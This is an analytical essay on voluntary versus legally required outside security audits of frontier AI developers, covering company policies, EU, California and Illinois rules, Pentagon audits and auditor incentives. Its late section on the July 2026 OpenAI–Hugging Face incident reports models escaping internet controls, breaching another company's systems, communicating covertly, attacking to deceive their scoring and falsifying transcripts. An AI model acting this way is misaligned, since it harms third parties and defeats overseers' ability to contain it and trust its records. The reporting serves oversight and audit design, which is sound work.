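Making reviews voluntary would not remove the problem, because a company could choose a scope it expects to pass. Karnofsky's account also includes evidence that public targets can work. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like its policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy made the goal clear to all of them. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, employees considering changes pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update. A published security audit might discourage exceptions to access rules in the same way.

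### The cost of going first

Anthropic abandoned some of its earlier commitments mainly because rivals might not make them. It argues that if one developer paused to build better protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", since burdensome measures with small benefits could provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

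This is a strong argument against promising to pause alone, or to withstand attacks from the most capable states. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve that protection within two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. An outside audit is a much smaller burden. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, so the fee for a yearly security audit is unlikely to decide which company leads the field. Repairs could cost much more, but the weaknesses would exist whether or not an auditor found them. The main burden of a binding clause would be a long delay to a release.

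Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real, but think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on its rivals. Their examples include minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. They expect such promises to burden the company relatively little and make it meaningfully more accountable.

A company worried about cost could also make its promise conditional. Anthropic already says it will make a significant effort to match a rival's safety measure if that measure is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. A developer could promise a yearly outside audit once two named competitors had done the same. Conditional promises are difficult when companies cannot see each other's protections, one reason Karnofsky gives for limiting Anthropic's commitments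 about competitors. Audits are easier to observe if each company publishes the auditor's name, the date and the scope. The White House accord may also narrow cost differences among its six signatories, though their pledge concerns safety practices in general.

The cost argument weakens as more developers accept the same duty, and would largely disappear if all of them had to. In its policy, Anthropic favours third-party governance of all relevant frontier developers, and asks countries that regulate to harmonise their standards so that companies do not benefit from the weakest rules. Williams and Freund think this reasoning obliges Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

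## The case for putting the duty in law

Supporters of a legal duty think voluntary promises are the wrong instrument because a company can withdraw its promise and its rivals need not make one. A law would bind every developer it covered until legislators changed it. Illinois has passed such a law, which requires yearly audits starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish information about their safety practices but not to undergo an audit. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside security review only if a company lacks the expertise to check its own defences.

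### Who wants a common rule

Some support comes from inside the industry, including from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators had by then removed an audit requirement from the bill, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that it wanted compulsory audits in 2025.

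A developer that asks for common rules may also have a commercial motive. If it already pays for outside reviews, a law adds little to its costs and raises its rivals' costs. This is a reason to read its proposals carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument that a rule for everyone removes the competitive disadvantage of adopting reviews first.

Outside the industry, a group of experts convened by California's governor recommended third-party assessments. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote a law on AI auditors that California adopted in September 2026. In a press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he argued that the state had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

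Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. One hires an outside team to test its security. The team finds a way to copy the weights, and the developer delays the release by two months to fix the problem. The other skips the test, launches on time, and gains customers because it knows less about its own security. A legal duty would require both to commission a test, although the first would still lose time if its repairs took longer.

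### The state of the rules in late 2026

The measures below differ in legal force and in what they ask of a developer.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Outside review of security |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Regular reviews "as appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
| California SB 53 | In force | No duty; the company describes its approach to third parties and to securing weights |
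| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No duty to have a yearly independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Yearly independent audit of compliance, including with the company's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No duty to be audited under SB 813; the two laws set up recognition and registration of auditors |
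| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator |

### The condition in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing and following the Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on model theft.

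Signatories must define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. Appendix 4.5 lists ways to obtain assurance that the defences meet this goal. The first is "independent external validation of security mitigation effectiveness if internal expertise is inadequate", through "regular independent external security reviews as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

The clause specifies "external" validation, which removes the ambiguity of a promise of merely "independent" validation. But it contains two conditions that the company assesses for itself. A developer with a large security team can conclude that it has adequate expertise and needs no outside validation. Even a developer that lacks the expertise has to judge how often a review is appropriate.

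A signatory may also depart from a listed measure, but it must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the choice in its Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. A company without enough internal expertise could therefore replace regular reviews with a single, deeper test by outsiders, but not with a test by its own staff, because the objective is external validation.

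The same appendix calls for frequent red-teaming, bug bounties on publicly accessible systems, and periodic tests of staff integrity. Only the bug bounties clearly involve outsiders.

Appendix 3.5 has a separate, stronger rule for evaluations of what models can do. Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search early and cannot find anyone suitable. The drafting dispute over outside assessment before release was about these evaluations. A company that evaluates a model without outsiders has to explain why, but the code doesn't ask for a comparable explanation for security, where internal checking is the default.

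### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The report must describe the Security Goal, the defences and how they meet the goal, including how far the defences follow guidance such as RAND's. Signatories must attach any available reports from outside security reviews, subject to existing confidentiality duties. This gives a public authority much better information than a company's published summary would, though the public does not see the report.

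The code's objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, state that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. Under the Act, the AI Office can request information and evaluate models, and the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

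Those fines are for breaches of the Act, which requires adequate security but does not mention regular outside reviews. If a signatory skipped a review, the AI Office could question its claim to have enough internal expertise. To justify a fine for poor security, the office would still have to show that the protection was inadequate, and it would need skilled staff to do so. When the code appeared in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its security chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

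### California: publish the approach and follow it

SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

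The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of the measures against them. Another is cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The company must then follow the approach it describes. It could address both subjects without promising an outside review, by writing that it relies on its own staff to test its security.

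The committee's analysis supports this reading. According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. When a company releases a new model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but that summary may contain nothing about attempts to steal the weights.

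An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped it and other provisions to address opposition. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

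The missing audit matters more because one of the definitions that survived counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could lose its weights to a criminal group and have no duty under this provision to tell the state until someone was hurt. An audit would be one of the few ways outsiders could learn of the security weakness before then.

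### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois adopted California's structure and added the audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law defines a large frontier developer by the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would be exempt from the audit even if its model were as dangerous as a large developer's, unless its affiliates' revenue brought the total above the revenue threshold.

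The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company it covers to retain a third party every year to audit the company's compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The statute sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public could wait well into 2028 or longer for the first report.

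Auditors will check compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the company's duty to implement and comply with its own framework. They must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. The audit covers security because the framework has to include practices for protecting unreleased weights. But the statute doesn't require anyone to test the systems that hold the weights by attacking them, and it sets no minimum level of protection for those systems.

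The audit will reveal more if the framework's commitments are specific. If the framework requires a second person to approve access to the weights, an auditor can search the records for breaches, but if it promises only appropriate restrictions, the auditor has far less to check.

The rules on independence are more precise than most company promises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and describe its methods. However, the company still chooses the auditor. The auditor must have expertise in "the safety of frontier models" but need not have any in network security, so a firm could qualify without employing anyone who knows how to break into a data centre.

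Auditors get all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company may require them to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions address many of the concerns about leaks, but they could also slow the audit and leave the auditor with little evidence if the company later disputes a finding.

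Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report must cover:

- whether the company substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations for improvement;
- the quality of the internal controls;
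- the people, methods and types of information involved in the audit.

The company may redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and information that affects public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The state has a right to request the report, but these redactions apply to that copy too. The attorney general could therefore read an auditor's statement that the company deviated from its security practices without being told how.

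The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have the audit or to follow the framework is a violation. An unfavourable audit does not block a model's release.

### Laws and pledges without an audit duty

New York's amended RAISE Act is closer to California's law than to Illinois's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it does not require annual independent audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

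California's two newer laws deal with the auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will have to demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405, signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

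These laws could make it easier to find good auditors and exclude poor ones. That would help a company that wants a credible review and a future legislature that wants to require one, but a company that would rather avoid scrutiny can ignore the laws.

The White House accord reaches further in one respect, because six competing companies made the same promise. This partly addresses the complaint that rivals need not match a careful developer. But a signatory can choose an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, and might have its models tested while nobody examines how its weights are protected. The accord is voluntary, so abandoning it carries no penalty of its own. Falsely claiming to have complied, however, could be illegal in California and Illinois, which prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

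### Cost and premature standards

Opponents of SB 53 included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry association opposed it unless amended. The official analysis does not record which of them objected to the audits, or why.

Cost is a weak objection to an audit duty that applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois also divides the cost of running its law among the large developers. The burden would grow if the state lowered the revenue threshold or if several jurisdictions required separate audits of the same controls.

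The objection that standards are premature is stronger. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet settled what those are for a frontier developer's whole safety programme. An auditor could follow a shallow method and claim that it was accepted practice. California's criteria for expert organisations are due the same month the Illinois duty begins, so companies may have to choose auditors before California has designated any.

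This problem is smaller for security, where a legislature could require outside tests of defences against criminals now and against the most capable states later. The Illinois audit covers the full framework from the start, including judgements about dangerous capabilities, for which methods are much less mature.

Numbers in legislation can also go out of date. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls under its strictest rules. The experts who led the code's drafting had assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They recommended revising the code regularly, for example every two years. A legal duty can be more adaptable if the statute fixes who must be reviewed and a regulator updates the tests.

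### Overlapping jurisdictions

A developer that sells its models widely will have to comply with several of these regimes. So far the US state laws are mostly compatible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and argues that they have created a national compliance standard in practice. Where the rules differ, a company can often satisfy them all by following the strictest. For example, California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and Illinois allows 72 hours, so a company that reports these incidents within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

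The same approach could work for audits. SB 813 requires California's agency to minimise duplicate work, including by accepting audits prepared for similar requirements. Illinois will let companies comply through a designated federal law or guidance document, but only if that law or document requires equivalent or stricter third-party audits, so a federal rule based on disclosure alone would not qualify.

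Legal duties are harder for a company to remove than voluntary promises, but they are not permanent. Congress could set a weaker national rule and bar states from going further, which could end the Illinois audit requirement before anyone completes an audit. Opposition can also remove an audit requirement before a bill passes, as happened in California.

### How liability affects the wording

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. California and Illinois both make it a violation when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and both leave the developer to write most of that framework.

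One hypothetical developer in California writes that an outside firm will test the protection of its weights by 30 June each year. Another writes that it may use outside testers where appropriate. Neither hires anyone. In July the attorney general could seek a penalty from the first company but would have great difficulty building a case against the second for the same conduct. A lawyer reviewing the first company's draft would therefore have good reason to suggest the second company's wording.

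The fine alone is a modest incentive. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine through bad publicity, lost customers and the documents it made public. Careful lawyers may also avoid a risk that costs little to remove.

California's law offers some protection against companies weakening their commitments. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This makes it more awkward to delete a firm promise, but places no burden on a company that never made one. The law may therefore do more to preserve existing promises than to encourage new ones.

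The Illinois audit could give companies more reason to write vague frameworks. An auditor is more likely to find deviations from a precise framework, and the company must publish them and send them to the attorney general. But the audit would also make a precise clause much more valuable to the public, because an outsider with access to the company's records would check whether the company had kept it.

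### Evidence from companies' compliance documents

OpenAI's documents fit the prediction. The company put its firm audit clause in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53, and used looser wording in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators.

This is suggestive, but a compliance document may describe current practice simply because regulators asked for a description. OpenAI also left its earlier audit clause in place, though a company determined to escape liability might have removed it. A separate document may not limit OpenAI's legal exposure either, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition too. If OpenAI stopped its audits but still described them as current practice, it could also face a claim that it had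 misled the public.

Anthropic likewise keeps a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53, which it published in December 2025, two months before it removed its audit clauses. Anthropic gave a reason other than liability for removing them, despite what the timing might suggest, and its current policy still contains some firm promises. The soft wording of its ASL-3 clause predates SB 53, so fear of penalties under that law cannot explain the wording, though it may discourage companies from replacing such clauses with firmer ones.

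Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the minimum requirements themselves. A statute could require each company to have an outside tester try to copy its model weights every year, and let the company choose the tester from an approved list. A company could not avoid the test by writing a vague framework.

Another option is to reward companies for accepting review. Under an early draft of SB 813, courts hearing lawsuits over injury or property damage would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but it could also have shielded a careless company that had found a lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit that follows the state's standards relevant in court but not conclusive, so a company gets some credit for the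 audit and a plaintiff can still show that the company's security was poor.

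## Whether outside reviews reveal weak security

The three positions differ over whether outside reviews find weaknesses that a company has missed or hidden. If they rarely do, a binding promise or a law requiring them would add little protection. The evidence suggests that outsiders can find serious weaknesses when they have enough access and no reason to please the company. Government assessors found that three-quarters of the US defence contractors they examined fell short of basic security rules. In an Indian experiment, auditors reported more honestly once the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. There is less evidence about AI developers. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, outside investigators added important facts to OpenAI's account, but the agreed scope of their work excluded the strength of OpenAI's security.

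### What a sample of records can detect

Suppose a company requires a second person to approve every request for access to its model weights, and an auditor checks a random sample of requests for that approval. If a share *p* of all requests broke the rule, the chance that a sample of *n* requests contains no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% violation rate and a sample of 25, that chance is 0.95^25, or about 28%.

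The table shows the chance that an auditor would miss every violation.

| Share of requests that broke the rule | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

A sample of 60 requests with no violations is fairly good evidence that staff broke the rule less than about 5% of the time, but poor evidence that they always followed it. If a company handled 10,000 requests in six months, a 1% violation rate would mean 100 violations, and an auditor who checked 60 requests would be more likely than not to see none of them.

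This is a serious limitation because an attacker may need only one gap. If a spy got a single unapproved request through among those 10,000, a sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. Sampling is good at finding habits, such as engineers routinely skipping approvals, but will usually miss a rare, deliberate bypass. However, many violations would be no use to a thief. An engineer may have obtained approval and forgotten to record it, or another layer of defence may have protected the weights anyway.

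Auditors can improve their chances of finding violations by looking where they are most likely. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests were urgent and all 100 violations occurred among them. The violation rate in that group would be 20%, and a sample of 25 urgent requests would miss every violation only about 0.4% of the time. Software could also search the whole log for missing approvals.

These methods work only if the log is complete and the company doesn't choose the sample. They also miss a thief who copies the weights by a route that creates no access request. To find such routes, a company needs testers who try to break in.

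### What official checks found at defence contractors

US Defense Department contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements set by NIST. For years, the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they met the requirements, and its assessors verified only some of those statements, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

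Over three years, those assessors examined 220 contractors and found that three-quarters had failed to put baseline controls in place and had to agree to fix the weaknesses. The head of the department's assessment centre gave these figures in README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. The figures do not show how many contractors had misreported their security, because some may have admitted the gaps beforehand. The 220 may also differ from the rest of the industry's roughly 220,000 companies.

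The department's inspector general, DoD OIG, published five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent use of the same requirements. For a 2019 audit, it selected 26 contractors without using a statistical method, then excluded 17 for reasons such as an expired contract or sensitive information being on government systems. It assessed the remaining nine and revisited one contractor from an earlier audit. An audit with such a small, nonstatistical sample can identify kinds of failure but can't estimate how common they are.

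Fraud investigations offer more direct evidence that contractors' own reports can be wrong. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) reports that investigators found inaccurate self-certifications in all five cases the inspector general supported. Prosecutors do not pick cases at random, so this result is weak evidence about the typical contractor.

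Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes another case, a November settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that the two companies lacked required controls and security plans, submitted inaccurate assessments, and made false claims for payment from January 2018 to October 2024. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The government did not identify any cyberattack, so if the allegations were true, the weaknesses lasted for years without a known breach to expose them.

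Contractors sometimes report substantial security gaps when they assess themselves. In a survey of 302 contractors, the average self-reported score was 51 out of a possible 110 in 2026, up from 33 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk (2026). But only 65% of those that had submitted a score were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

Contractors may have become less confident because they examined their systems more closely as mandatory outside audits approached, but the survey does not establish this. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the survey was commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors and could benefit from their doubts.

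### Why the Pentagon suspended its audits

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to require many contractors to hire an accredited outside assessor. It began in November 2025 with self-assessments, and the outside audits were due to start a year later. The Pentagon suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026. According to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, small suppliers had complained of high costs and long waits for assessors, and some were reconsidering defence work.

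In September, the department told its contracting officers to remove the audit requirement from existing contracts and open tenders. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports official estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. Most of the cost would therefore remain if companies assessed themselves, although the two groups may have different systems to protect. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one company with five employees received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any necessary repairs.

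The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also questioned what the assessments achieved. She said that "compliance doesn't equal security" because it only measures a company at one point in time. This is a fair criticism of a checklist audit, but it applies equally to the self-assessments the department kept. Her office says it will also continue some assessments by government staff.

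The programme also had trouble with its assessors. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* reports that auditors reviewed 11 assessment firms and found good evidence that the firms met 10 of the 12 conditions for authorisation, but also found weaknesses in the vetting process. README reported that in the programme's early years, some companies seeking accreditation had helped to fund the body that would grant it. An audit requirement therefore needs to include checks on the auditors.

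GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, recommended that the department identify outside factors that could seriously affect the programme and plan for them. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The audits were still suspended on 18 November.

The evidence from the defence industry supports doubts about self-assessment more strongly than it supports hiring outside auditors. Government staff carried out the checks that found widespread failures. The Pentagon suspended the outside audits before they became compulsory, so nobody can yet compare private assessors' findings across the industry with the government's.

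Cost should be a much smaller problem for AI developers with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. They may also have better security than a small parts manufacturer, so three-quarters of them would not necessarily fail. But even developers with large security teams have commercial reasons to describe their security favourably. Most AI companies would also be harder to assess, because their frameworks do not contain a list as precise as the Pentagon's 110 requirements.

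### Breaches at certified companies

A company can suffer a major breach soon after an outside assessor approves its security. The US retailer Target obtained certification under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, attackers using login details stolen from a contractor began copying customers' card data. They took about 40 million card numbers.

Card companies have argued that such cases do not discredit the standard. After a breach at Heartland Payment Systems, another certified company, a Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. If so, the certificates were poor evidence of compliance. Either assessors had missed faults or the companies' security had deteriorated since the assessment, and a customer could not have detected either problem from the certificate.

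These cases do not show that certification is useless, because the breaches it prevents never appear in the news. Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies would not show whether certification works either, because certified companies may hold more valuable data and attract more attacks, and they may be better at noticing intrusions.

Certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal. Edelman argued that a seal with lax requirements appeals most to businesses that struggle to earn trust in other ways. Sites with a stricter seal did better.

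Edelman studied whether websites were honest, not whether they could resist hackers, but his result is a warning about lenient auditors. It probably applies less to SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, because large customers often expect these from careful and careless suppliers alike. The Target case is more relevant to AI companies, because a developer may change its systems within weeks of an audit, and an attacker may enter through a supplier that the auditor never examined.

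### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may have a financial reason not to report a problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor.

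The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for a different system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technicians repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

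This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can change both what auditors report and how companies behave. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new payment system from that of the repeated measurements.

Pollution measurements are easier to repeat than security tests. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but a second team of hackers may find a different weakness, which wouldn't prove that the first team was dishonest. Checks on records are easier to repeat than hacking tests. A second auditor could examine the same 60 access requests and see whether the first missed any that lacked approval.

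Random assignment would also be difficult if only a few firms could audit a frontier developer. A central fund would not need many firms, since an industry body or regulator could collect the fees and pay whichever qualified auditor it appointed. The Illinois law does not set up such a fund, so an auditor there may still hope the developer will hire it again.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could repeat part of an audit, much as the technicians did in Gujarat.

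### What outsiders added to OpenAI's account

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could find and exploit security flaws. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

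OpenAI did not discover the breach for about a week. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI's monitoring had identified the cause. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its models were responsible. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's own technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

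OpenAI then brought in the security company CrowdStrike and researchers from METR and Redwood Research. According to OpenAI (2026), CrowdStrike helped it check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. The researchers studied the models' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a separate 91-page report.

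The outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes in detail how the attack spread. About 1,200 AI agents, each a separate run of a model, had found a way to communicate even though OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

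METR and Redwood also reported that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Press reports had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had already worked out how to produce answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they saw were minor experiments, but an auditor relying on such records would need to check whether the system under investigation could alter them.

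### The limits of the investigators' access

METR and Redwood had far more access than a member of the public, but OpenAI retained control over important parts of the work.

| Subject | What the investigators had | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI over three visits | The original plan was a single two-day visit |
| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | The investigation of OpenAI's own response was out of scope |
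| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries | No direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis | No ability to question the main model involved |
| Scope | Seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour | No assessment of safeguards, the extent of the breach or planned repairs |
| Publication | The right to describe the terms and say whether important information was missing | OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

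The extra visits improved the report. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. On the third visit, they learned that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name.

The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete by choosing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this they concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity. A security auditor could test an access log similarly, by choosing known events from another source and checking that each appears in the log.

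The three investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that they did not always catch quickly. Some of the agents involved in the incident had also been running on that model. The investigators therefore depended partly on the technology they were investigating, though this does not show that its analysis was biased.

The investigators' dependence on OpenAI's cooperation also affected the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the work. It disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure supports the argument for a legal duty, since investigators would have less reason to be tactful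 if companies had to let them in.

A reader's comment on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, calls for access and editorial independence like those of US transport accident investigators, with a law to require them after serious incidents if companies do not agree. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had said a full investigation, including the causes of the behaviour in training and the likely effect of the company's fixes, could take weeks or months. METR also saw value in shorter investigations that establish basic facts quickly.

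For readers concerned about stolen weights, the main gap in the outside report is the security of OpenAI's own systems. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident, and it sets out plans to strengthen its research infrastructure. METR and Redwood did not see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The models also continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, the last day the investigation covered. Readers therefore cannot learn from the outside report whether the same weaknesses might have exposed model weights or whether OpenAI has fixed them.

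The incident also does not show that an earlier outside audit would have prevented the attack. The agents communicated through a shared internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart. An expert who reviewed the test environment might have noticed this, but one who reviewed only the systems that store weights could have missed it. Auditors would need to trace connections between systems that the company considers separate.

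### When the test itself creates exposure

An outside test can itself cause an incident, even when nobody leaks a secret. Some of the incidents in 2026 arose in misconfigured tests that involved an outside contractor. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. OpenAI described these incidents as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

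When a developer supplies the model and a contractor builds all or part of the test environment, each may assume that the other has blocked access to the internet. A model that is good at hacking could then reach the systems of a company that never agreed to take part. The danger increases if the developer has switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

These tests measured what models could do, and a review of access records would not create the same danger. But a company that wants to know whether an AI system could steal its weights might ask outsiders to run a capable model against its defences. Beforehand, both sides should check from inside the test environment that it is sealed, agree who will monitor it, and make sure either side can stop the test. Using fake weights would limit the damage if the setup still failed.

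## What the public can check today

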